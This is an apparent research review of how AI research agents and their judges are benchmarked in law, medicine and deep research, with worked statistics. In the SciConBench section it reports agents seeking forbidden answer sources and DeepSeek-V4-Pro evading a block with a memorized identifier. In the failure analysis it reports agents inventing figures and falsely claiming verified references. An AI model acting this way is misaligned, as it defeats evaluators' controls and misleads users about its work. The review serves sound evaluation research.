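√((*V*ₘ + *t*²*V*ₐ + (1 − *t*)²*V*_b) / (*a* − *b*)²),

where each *V* is the squared standard error of the quantity in its subscript. This gives 3.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected rate, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to 60%. Having the judge grade more claims would help little. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error would stay near 2.9 points until people checked more examples.

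### Do judges favor models from their own family?

An AI judge may favor text from models made by its own developer. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored about 85% when judging answers from Microsoft's New Bing, which also ran on GPT-4, and warns that this overlap could have biased the result.

This bias matters more than ordinary strictness because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose 55% of model A's citations and 60% of model B's are good, and the judge accepts 95% of the good ones from both. If it accepts 35% of A's bad citations but only 20% of B's, A will score 68% and B 65%. Applying the same correction to both models would leave them in the wrong order. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model solves this problem.

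Leung's test cannot show how large the bias is in citation checking, because all the claims came from one report. To measure it, people would have to label citations from several model families, and judges from each family would have to grade all of them.

One response is to use judges from more than one model family. Chaganti graded the laptop model's citations with a checker from a different family than the tool that repaired them, then graded every claim again with a second independent checker. With both checkers, claims were better supported when the model was shown more of each source. Their results agreed less closely on whether support became equally good for the right papers and for whatever the search returned.

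A panel of judges reduces errors only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 20% of bad citations and their errors are independent, a majority of them will accept about 10%. The majority will still accept 20% if all three judges accept the same bad citations.

Judges from different companies can make many of the same errors. In Leung's test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 93.6% of decisions, but their published scores imply that each agreed with the human-reviewed labels only about 83% or 84% of the time. Both must therefore have been wrong on about 13% of decisions, which is roughly four-fifths of each judge's errors. The unclear topic question probably accounts for many of these shared errors.

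People therefore need to check some of the verdicts on which the judges agree, because an audit that covers only disagreements will miss every shared error. They should also check some of the citations that the judges rejected, since rejecting good citations was the more common fault in Leung's test.

Human checking is slow and expensive. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer with 11 claims. Human checkers also disagree. Two annotators labeled 222 answers for *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer information-seeking questions. Their agreement (κ) was only 0.58 before they discussed their differences and 0.79 afterward. Auditors should record their verdicts before they see the judge's, because otherwise they may follow it.

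## How large is the gap between reported scores and performance in professional research?

The gap can be very large. In November 2026, the leading model in one test of legal work met 96% of the grading criteria but met all of them on only 27% of the tasks. In a 2026 study of medical questions, the best agent's score fell by a third when it could no longer look up the published answer. These and other cases in law, medicine and physics point to four causes: partial credit, answers that models can find online, tests chosen by companies with a product to sell, and long tasks in which one mistake spoils the result.

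### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Some legal database providers have promised citations free of hallucinations, relying on retrieval to give the model the right documents. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI research tool.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such promises. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, and checked the answers from three commercial tools and GPT-4 by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the point of the question, or stated correct facts without citing a source.

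The commercial tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two commercial tools. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave complete answers to fewer than 40% of the questions. It hallucinated in at least 17% of all its answers, so more than two-fifths of its complete answers were wrong.

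In one example, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. A tool can make this kind of mistake while citing a real case that contains the rule it describes. This may explain why the measured error rates differ so much from the vendors' promises. Magesh and colleagues note that marketing materials often leave "hallucination-free citations" undefined, and the phrase could mean only that the cited cases exist. A tool could meet that standard and still misstate the law in a third of its answers.

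The researchers designed the questions to expose weaknesses, and at least one contained a false premise about how a judge had voted, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday questions. The researchers tested products from the time of GPT-4. The newer legal tests below cover different work, so we can't tell from them whether these tools have improved.

### Nearly all the criteria, few of the tasks

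Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. For each task, the model gets a short instruction, like one a partner would give a junior lawyer, and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant. It must produce a finished piece of work.

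One task concerns a fictional $458 million sale of a software company. The model has to find the contracts that a change of ownership would affect, assess the risk to the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. One criterion requires the memo to point out that a license would stop being exclusive after the sale.

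Graders can report either the *criterion pass rate*, which is the share of criteria that the work meets, or the *all-pass rate*, which is the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion. Harvey uses the all-pass rate because a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful. Either of the missing risks could change the terms of the deal.

Claude Opus 5 had an all-pass rate of 11.7% in July 2026, according to Harvey (2026), and reportedly met about 94% of the individual criteria. Two months earlier, the best all-pass rate was 7.1%, for Claude Opus 4.7 (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*).

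LAB has about 75,000 criteria, or 60 per task. If a model had a 94% chance of meeting each one and its failures were independent, it would complete

0.94⁶⁰ ≈ 2.4%

of the tasks. The actual rate was almost five times as high, so the failures must cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others.

This result means that either some tasks are much easier or shorter than others, or failures within a task occur together, and probably both. In the software task, each legal issue accounts for four to nine criteria, so a model that overlooks one issue fails several at once. Differences in difficulty between the criteria of one task can't explain the result, because for independent criteria with a given average pass rate, the chance of passing all of them is highest when they are equally hard.

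The clustering is only partial, though. If a model always met or missed all the criteria for an issue together, nine issues at 94% each would give an all-pass rate of 57%. The observed rate of 11.7% is about what 35 independent criteria at 94% each would give.

On average, Opus 5 would have missed about 3.6 of 60 criteria per task, or about four in each task it did not complete. A lawyer could probably correct four faults quickly, but finding them may mean checking all 60 points, which would take much of the time the model was supposed to save.

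Small differences in the criterion pass rate can also mean large differences in how often a piece of work passes every criterion. If failures stayed equally clustered, raising the criterion pass rate from 94% to 98% would raise the all-pass rate from about 12% to 49%.

### Newer models and the limits of all-pass grading

Vals AI tests newer models on a private set of 120 LAB tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) includes these results for November 19, 2026:

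| Model | Tasks with every criterion met | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | 95.5% |
| Wonder | 23.8% | 96.0% |
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 94.6% |

With 120 tasks, the standard error of the top score is about 4 points, so the order of the first few models could be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is too large for that. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and came first on AA-Omniscience, but it completed 5.0% of these tasks and came 37th of 44, so its expert benchmark scores would have been a poor reason to choose it for this work.

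All-pass grading magnifies faults in the rubric and the judge. One criterion that nobody can meet makes a whole task impossible. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private set before the current version, and if each belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a document meets, a document that meets all 60 of a task's criteria will pass only 55% of the time.

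Neither of Harvey's two articles on the benchmark gives a score for human lawyers. The model met every criterion in only 27% of tasks, but a competent junior lawyer might also miss a criterion or two in most tasks, so this result doesn't show how far the model is from a professional.

### Documents that pass the rubric but mislead the reader

A rubric lists what a document should contain, so grading with one can miss a false statement that nobody anticipated. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own edition of the benchmark, changed its scoring to address this.

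Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes the first version, which used the ordinary all-pass rate. Claude Fable 5 led in July, passing 14.2% of tasks and 93.6% of criteria, and 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* describes version 1.1, which also checks every document the model produces against the files it received. A document gets no credit if it contains even one *material* hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Smaller errors, which are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, don't change the score.

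Three model judges, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, grade each document. The score is the average share of judges who find that the document meets every criterion. A task scores zero if its document contains a material hallucination. The table shows results from late 2026 for each model at its highest listed setting.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
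| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Wonder | 95.1% | 0.89 | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria of these models but also had the most material hallucinations, at 1.68 per task. Length may explain both, because a longer document has more chances to meet a criterion and to contain a false statement. A law firm that compared only criterion pass rates would have preferred Muse Spark 1.3 to Astra for Law, which had about one material hallucination per 33 tasks.

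The check for hallucinations may change the order of models as well as their scores. In Vals AI's edition, which doesn't have this check, Qwen 4 Max completed more tasks than GPT-6.2 Astra (21.3% against 16.3%). In the edition with the check, GPT-6.2 Astra led 15.0% to 9.4%. The two editions also use different judges and software, and Vals AI warns against comparing their results, so the check may not fully explain the reversal.

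Both editions mostly test work on documents the model already has, so they provide little evidence of whether it can find the right statute or precedent, which Magesh and colleagues examined.

### Medical questions with answers already online

Cochrane reviews are a demanding standard for medical research tools. In each one, experts collect the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and summarize their findings. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) turns these reviews into a benchmark called SciConBench. An agent gets a review's question, searches the web and writes a one-paragraph conclusion.

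Software splits the agent's conclusion and the experts' conclusion into single facts, and a model judge compares them. The scores are

factual precision = (share of the agent's facts that the review supports) × (1 − share that the review contradicts)

factual recall = share of the experts' facts that the agent's conclusion contains.

*Factual F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. Suppose an agent states 20 facts and covers four of the experts' ten. The review supports nine of the agent's facts and contradicts one. The agent's precision is 0.45 × 0.95, or 0.43, its recall is 0.40, and its F1 is 0.41.

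An agent can get a high score without weighing any evidence if it finds the Cochrane review. The researchers therefore ran the test twice, once with open web access and once in a "clean room" that blocked Cochrane's own pages, web pages that mentioned Cochrane, and search results published after the review. The test used 268 reviews published after the end of January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the main models.

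| System | No search | Open web | Answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 deep research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini deep research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Perplexity deep research | – | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Perplexity reasoning model | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

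Every system scored lower in the clean room, where the answers were out of reach, than on the open web, by 0.020 to 0.172. Searching the open web raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.091 over answering from memory, but searching the remaining literature in the clean room raised it by only 0.006.

Jung writes in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that the logs showed agents looking for the Cochrane reviews even though their instructions forbade it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the team tested later, got around the filter by using a memorized identifier to request a review from a database. The team has since blocked that route.

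The filter could have blocked legitimate medical papers, since many mention Cochrane, but this probably accounts for only a small part of the drop. When the researchers checked 150 search results and pages by hand, at least 88% of what the filter had removed from each tool did give the answer away.

### What a factual F1 of 0.337 means

In the clean room, the reviews supported 45.0% of the facts in o3 deep research's answers and contradicted 6.3%. The other 48.7% had no clear support in the reviews, but some of them may be true, so a score of 0.337 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the statements were false. The scoring also penalizes long answers. GPT-5.1 stated about 53 facts per answer, while the experts' conclusions averaged between ten and eleven.

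The reviews contradicted only about one in sixteen of o3 deep research's facts, but 73.1% of its conclusions contained at least one contradicted fact. In 18 of the 20 logs that the researchers read, the agent made errors when combining the evidence, such as overstating its certainty or making up the size of an effect. Only six logs showed errors in finding or choosing sources.

The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers. This confirms that the scoring recognizes a matching answer, but an expert working independently from the same evidence would probably score lower. The gap between 0.337 and 0.95 therefore overstates how far the agents are from human experts, though nobody has measured by how much.

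In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models in the clean room on 185 recent reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312. The reviews differed from those in the first test, so the improvement from 0.337 to 0.411 is only approximate. The project's website, Princeton University's *SciConBench*, adds new models and reviews every month.

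The researchers also tested three products that people already use for medical questions, without blocking anything. OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, scored 0.522. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384 and its AI Mode scored 0.361. About half of OpenEvidence's conclusions contradicted the Cochrane review at least once, even though the review was available online.

### The same kind of question, with scores near 0.9

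A second test based on Cochrane reviews produced much higher scores. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) gave four models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Super, Muse Glimmer and Ornith 1.5) 65 questions from 50 reviews published between July and October 2026. The models searched two databases of medical papers, PubMed and Europe PMC, instead of the open web. When they could find the review a question came from, their average scores ranged from 0.839 to 0.895.

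The scoring probably explains much of the difference from SciConBench. Gumus's rubrics give points for a short list of elements, such as the direction and size of the effect, the certainty of the evidence and the harms. They deduct points for certain faults, such as citing a source the agent never retrieved, but not for every extra fact. An answer can therefore earn nearly full marks under these rubrics but a mediocre F1 on SciConBench. Gumus drafted the rubrics alone, and the results so far include no grading by physicians.

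With the review hidden, the scores fell to between 0.320 and 0.570. Much of this larger drop came from a technical limit of 40 messages between each agent and its tools, and 43 of 160 attempts ended without an answer. Finished answers averaged 0.56 to 0.64, which is 0.2 to 0.3 below the agents' scores on the same set of questions when the review was available, though the questions they finished may have been the easier ones. On 24 questions, doubling the limit raised Muse Glimmer's score from 0.275 to 0.569.

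When the review was available, 2.3% of answers failed if the agent had read it, compared with 29.8% if the agent had never retrieved it. On average, the agents retrieved only about 4% to 6% of the papers in the review's reference list. When they scored well, they were reporting the review's synthesis and had seen too little of the evidence to produce their own.

That is often what a user wants. A doctor who asks whether a treatment works is better off with a faithful account of the latest Cochrane review than with an agent's own attempt at one. The score with the review available is a fair guide to performance on such questions. But a researcher writing the first review of a subject has no finished answer to find, so the relevant score is the one with answers blocked.

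The two studies also report different kinds of errors when agents work without the review. Jung and colleagues describe agents overstating weak evidence. In Gumus's sample of 17 failed answers with the review hidden, ten stated less certainty than the review and only two overclaimed. The models and instructions differed, so a user can't assume that agents always err in the same direction.

### Whole papers and a physics library

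Some AI systems write complete research papers. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi et al. compared six of them on MedResearchBench, a set of three tasks that use data from NHANES, a US health survey. The share of invented references ranged from 2.9% to 36.8% across the systems. Invented references also appear in published papers.

Changing the grader moved one system from last place to first. It scored 55.5 points when a single model judged the papers and 81.8 when the researchers combined several model judges with automatic checks of references and reporting rules. However, the researchers had also added software that verified and repaired the system's references, which raised its citation score from 40.0 to 90.9 and its total from 68.9 to 81.8.

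A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, objects that the check tests only whether the replacement references exist, not whether they support the text. The reviewer also recalculates the lowest rate as 4.1%, or two bad references out of 49. With so few references, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, so the results are better evidence of which systems are very bad than of which one is best.

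In *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), physics specialists graded six systems on 67 questions about cuprates, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The systems included commercial models and a custom one that retrieved text and images from 1,726 papers that experts had chosen. The specialists assessed balance between competing views, completeness, brevity, supporting evidence and the relevance of images.

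Systems that retrieved from the curated papers did better than the commercial models, especially on completeness and evidence. This suggests that a good library can matter more than the choice of model. But the comparison favors the custom system, because specialists had assembled its collection for this field and one of the five criteria rewards relevant images, which it was built to find. A researcher without such a library should expect less, and newer models with better search may have narrowed the difference.

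Expert grading like this can measure things that an answer key cannot, such as whether a summary is fair to both sides of a dispute. But it is slow, so it is hard to repeat for every new model.

### Who chooses the test

Companies that sell research tools increasingly publish their own benchmarks. In May 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) presented CoCoBench, a set of hundreds of legal tasks with model answers. More than 100 legal experts contributed to it. In August, Thomson Reuters (2026) argued that pass-or-fail criteria can hide serious faults, such as citing a real authority that does not support the point. The criticism is reasonable, but it also favors the company's own benchmark over those of competitors such as Harvey, which use pass-or-fail criteria.

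Harvey also has a commercial interest in its findings. Its results make the leading models look bad even though it offers those models to its customers, which is some reason to trust the results. But its first report also concludes that no single model is enough and that the best legal products will combine several.

These cases are weaker evidence about vendor-chosen tests than about partial credit or leaked answers. The "nearly zero" claim about Westlaw came with no published test, so it can't show that a company's benchmark was biased. Epoch AI checked developers' GPQA Diamond scores and found them accurate, but a company can report every number correctly and still choose tasks and scoring that suit its product. Only an outside test, such as the one by Magesh and colleagues, is likely to reveal that.

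### Long tasks

One failed step can spoil the result of a long task, just as one missed criterion does in LAB. In AstaBench, a test of scientific work from the non-profit research institute Ai2, an agent often completed 60% to 70% of the required steps and still failed the task (Ai2, 2026).

However, long tasks do not always lead to low scores. *Terminal-Bench-Science* has agents carry out 70 workflows from researchers' own work on a computer, and automatic tests check the results. In the first results from Terminal-Bench, the project behind it, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 30.0%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has since reached 68.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 has reached 63.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*.

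The opportunity to notice and correct errors probably matters more than the number of steps. An agent that writes an analysis program can run it to see whether it works, but an agent that writes a legal memo has to reread its draft against the documents. In Harvey's first results, agents that revised their work after checking it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, and those that skipped the review scored 1.2 points lower. These are only correlations, but the differences are sizable given that the best model completed 7.1% of the tasks.

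## What do current tests of deep research agents measure, and what do they miss?

Current tests of deep research agents mostly measure whether a report covers its subject, follows instructions and reads well. Some also check whether the cited pages support the report's claims, usually in a separate score that gets less attention, but few check whether the claims are true.

### Where the tasks and criteria come from

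For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 96,147 queries that people had put to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out 44,019 that called for deep research and sorted them into 22 subjects. Experienced specialists then wrote 100 new tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with the same proportion in each subject. The mix of subjects therefore reflects real demand, but the tasks are not users' actual queries.

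Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), from Salesforce and two universities, built the 100 tasks of *LiveResearchBench* with more than 1,500 hours of human work. The team asked people what they would want from a research agent, and specialists drafted questions to match. Two commercial agents suggested points to clarify, and the specialists tightened the wording. Some tasks ask for information up to the day of the test, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each task, and people reviewed it in several rounds.

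In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly from Scale AI, argue that people who review a model's draft tend to stay too close to it. Their test has 101 tasks and 2,593 grading criteria. Three people in turn wrote and revised each task and its criteria, which took more than 2,800 hours in total. These "experts" had strong technical backgrounds and chose familiar subjects, but they were not necessarily specialists in them. When the team had a model rewrite the criteria in more detail, agreement between model judges and people fell by 15 to 22 points. This is evidence against letting a model elaborate good criteria, but it is less relevant to LiveResearchBench's method, in which people correct a model's draft.

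*DRACO* (2026) comes from Perplexity, which sells one of the agents tested. The company sampled 1,000 user requests from autumn 2025 whose answers had left the users dissatisfied. A model removed personal details and made the requests more demanding. For example, a few words about the industrial automation market became a four-part assignment on Saudi Arabia, including the contracts of two named companies. Further filtering left 100 tasks. Specialists, including doctors and lawyers, wrote about 39 grading criteria per task with a model's help.

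The specialists had to revise the criteria for any task on which Perplexity's own agent scored above 90%, which was about 45% of the tasks. This rule and the choice of requests that had gone badly should both have made the test harder for Perplexity's agent than for its competitors. But Perplexity knows its users' requests better than any competitor does and can tune its agent to them.

| Test | Who wrote the criteria | Does the grading open cited pages? | Highest reported score |
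|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | A model | Yes, for a separate score | 58.0 (2026) |
| LiveResearchBench | GPT-5, with human review | For three systems, on two kinds of task | 73.7 (2025) |
| ResearchRubrics | People | No | 67.7% (2025) |
| DRACO | Specialists, with a model's help | No such step described | 86.4% (June 2026) |

Each test has its own scale, so the scores in different rows are not comparable.

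### Scoring one report

In one ResearchRubrics task, the agent must judge whether social media has done society more good than harm and give evidence for both sides in each area of life. The table shows three of the task's criteria and the verdicts on a sample report. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points with partial credit | Points without |
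|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers at least five areas, such as politics and the economy | +5 | Met | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions laws or regulation in at least one area | +3 | Not met | 0 | 0 |
| Makes sweeping statements without citations, especially about mental health | −4 | Partly met | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 5 |

The final score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights, here 8. The report scores 3/8 (37.5%) with partial credit and 5/8 (62.5%) without it. A full rubric has 20 to 43 criteria, so a single verdict usually affects the score much less than it does here.

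Without partial credit, "partly met" counts as "not met", so the penalty disappears and the report scores higher. Dropping partial credit therefore makes the test stricter about a report's merits but more lenient about its faults. The added strictness had the larger effect in the full results, where Google's agent, the best of three, scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without. Agreement between model judges and people (F1) was 0.53–0.57 with partial credit and 0.72–0.76 without, though two possible verdicts are easier to agree on than three.

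The judge receives the task, the report and the criterion, but not the cited pages. A report could therefore avoid the penalty in the last row if each sweeping statement had a link, even an irrelevant one.

### What a score of 50 means on DeepResearch Bench

DeepResearch Bench scores the quality of a report by comparison. A model judge writes criteria for each task under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It then scores both the report and a reference report that Google's agent had written by April 2025. If the new report gets *T* points and the reference gets *R*, then

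quality score = 100 × *T* / (*T* + *R*).

A report as good as the reference scores 50, and one that earns twice as many points as the reference scores only 67. In the original study, Google's agent came first with 48.9, close to the 50 expected when an agent is compared with its own work. OpenAI's agent scored 47.0, Perplexity's 42.3 and Grok's 40.2.

These scores are easy to misread because 51 out of 100 means that an agent's reports were slightly better than the references. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a later result for Google's agent, scored by the same method, as "only" 51.

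Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a score of 58.0 for their agent, DuMate-DeepResearch, which means it earned roughly 38% more points than the reference. It is hard to say how much better this is than the 2025 score of 48.9, because the judge may have been different. In May 2026, DeepResearch Bench's project page announced that GPT-5.5 would replace Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge of quality, with a new leaderboard, because Google was about to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro.

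### Do the judges agree with people?

Du and colleagues had specialists rate reports from four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks, with three people per task. When comparing two reports, the judge preferred the same one as the specialists 71% of the time, while the specialists agreed with one another 68% of the time. So the judge matches specialists' preferences about as well as another specialist would, but the specialists often disagreed. On 13 of the 50 tasks, they agreed so poorly that the team left those tasks out of part of its analysis.

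The paper also gives a correlation of 0.995 between the judge's and people's average scores for each agent, but with only four agents, this is weaker evidence than it looks. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the correlation is 0.90, although GPT-5.5 agrees with people slightly more often on pairs of reports, at 73%.

Model judges agree with people more often when they are given narrower questions. On LiveResearchBench, they agreed with people in 82% of cases on whether a report contradicts itself, and in 98% or more on presentation and coverage. When a model gave a report one overall mark out of 10, agreement fell below 60%. Wang and colleagues found that model judges rarely checked for faults in reports they had judged good overall.

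DRACO's scores depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's best agent scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. Perplexity reports that the order of the systems was the same with all three, but its own figures show an exception:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent (with Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
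| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| Google's agent | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI's o3 agent | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5 points below OpenAI's agent when Gemini was the judge and 9 points above it when Claude was. Switching the judge from Gemini to Claude raised the scores of the two plain Claude models by 10 to 12 points and no other system's score by more than 5. This could be because the Claude judge favors models from its own family. It could also be because the Gemini judge is unusually hard on Claude models, since Opus 4.5 also drew level with OpenAI's agent when GPT-5.2 was the judge.

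This matters because the highest DRACO scores come from Anthropic, which tested its own models with a Claude judge. By June 2026, Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, ranked Claude Mythos 5 first, with 86.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% in Anthropic's test but 58.8% when OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, tested it with a Gemini judge. The two tests may have differed in other ways too, but this gap of about 22 points is larger than the 8.7-point gap between Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 77.7%.

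### How research agents fail

A total score doesn't show what went wrong. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a team led by the phone maker OPPO, analyzed about 1,000 reports to find out. They developed and used FINDER, a version of DeepResearch Bench's 100 tasks with more detailed instructions and 419 added checklist items, and DEFT, a classification of failures.

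To build DEFT, the team had five language models describe the failures in the agents' work and merged the descriptions into 51 concepts. Human experts then labeled samples, discussed their disagreements and reduced the concepts to 14 classes. The table shows the seven largest.

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Invents content | 19.0% |
| Gathers too little information | 16.3% |
| Analyzes the subject superficially | 11.1% |
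| Departs from the specified content | 10.7% |
| Misunderstands the request | 10.6% |
| Fails to cross-check important or conflicting information | 8.7% |
| Sticks to a plan that isn't working | 5.6% |
| Seven other classes | 18.1% |

The Decoder reports that one agent invented a figure, writing that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although no such figure is public. Another agent listed 24 references and said it had verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of original research. Agents can also invent content after a failed search. One agent couldn't get access to a database it had planned to analyze, so it filled the section with made-up material.

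The 19% is a share of failures, not of all reports or claims. The team calls these failures "strategic content fabrication", but it classified the agents' output and did not test whether they intended to deceive.

The exact percentages are also less certain than they look. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's labels with experts' labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was good, averaging 0.82 and 0.85 for two agents, but the comparison used three broad groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation), not the 14 classes. It therefore supports the finding that 39% of failures arose in generation (writing the report) better than the 19% figure for invention.

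FINDER also turns the number of failures into a score, with a formula that makes agents look better than a simple count would. For *E* failures on 100 tasks, the score is

100 × cos(*E*/100 × π/2).

Google's agent got 89.8 for generation, which corresponds to 29 failures. Subtracting the failures from 100 would have given 71.

### How a combined score hides unreliable sourcing

DeepResearch Bench uses software to clean up a report's citation formatting before its judge scores the report's quality, because long links interfere with the scoring. The judge doesn't open the links, so invented ones don't necessarily lower the quality score. Google's agent had the highest quality score in the original study. It also had the highest share of invented links, 13.3%, in the link study by Rao and colleagues, which used the same 100 questions.

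DeepResearch Bench also has a separate test for citations, in which a model judge compares each claim with the page it cites. Google's agent had a lower accuracy on this test than Perplexity's (81.4% against 90.2%), but it had more supported citations per report (111 against 31). These figures can be useful to researchers, but the "overall" score that developers quote, such as DuMate's 58.0, covers only report quality.

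FINDER's results show a wider gap between checklist scores and citation accuracy. The MiroFlow agent, working in English, passed 72.2% of the checklist items, more than any other system. Only 22.7% of its citations supported their claims, and its reports averaged two supported citations each. OpenAI's o3 agent passed 57.5% of the items, and 66.0% of its citations supported their claims.

Some of FINDER's citation figures are not credible. Perplexity's agent scored 90.2% for citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench and 5.3% on FINDER, yet its number of supported citations per report hardly changed, from 31 to 29. If 29 supported citations were 5.3% of the total, each report would have had about 560 citations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their stricter instructions lowered the citation scores, but a fault in extracting the citations seems more likely for this agent.

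LiveResearchBench's headline score is the average of four scores: presentation, consistency, coverage, and whether factual claims have citations. It does not include whether those citations are accurate. Open Deep Research, an open-source system running on GPT-5, came first of 17 with 73.7. LiveResearchBench found an average of 91.9 citation errors in each of the system's market-analysis reports, including 68.4 cases in which the cited page did not support the claim. GPT-5 with ordinary web search came second with 73.1 and had 65.0 errors per report. These are counts rather than rates, so a report with more citations has more chances for error. Even so, the headline scores don't show that these reports had dozens of citation errors on average.

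Agents with opposite weaknesses can also get similar average scores. OpenAI's o3 agent scored 85.0 for coverage and 30.9 for attaching citations to its claims, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50.8 and 47.2. Their overall averages were 62.9 and 61.8.

A combined score that includes sourcing may still give it too little weight to matter. Citations account for about 12% of DRACO's criteria, so an agent that failed all of those and passed the rest would have a pass rate of about 88%, higher than the 72.8% of the best agent in Perplexity's study.

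### Truth, consequences and unanswerable questions

In one LiveResearchBench task, the agent has to report the size of the US market for enterprise AI services in 2024 and 2025. One checklist item is whether the report gives the market size for those years, so any figure passes. A false figure wouldn't lower the consistency score either, as long as the report used the same figure throughout. It would also pass DeepResearch Bench's citation test if the cited page contained it.

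DRACO does more to test whether a report is true. About half its criteria are specific facts that the report must state correctly, whatever its sources contain. But specialists have to anticipate each fact, so the test may miss a false statement about something else. ResearchRubrics also penalizes some factual errors, but much less systematically.

A different test with a similar name, Deep Research Bench, has answers that people worked out in advance. According to FutureSearch's *Deep Research Bench Leaderboard Goes Live*, each of its 91 tasks comes with 10,000 to 100,000 stored web pages, so the evidence doesn't change between runs. Its scoring methods include precision, recall and right-or-wrong marking, according to Epoch AI. It is a better test of accuracy, but it grades answers, not the sourcing of a full report.

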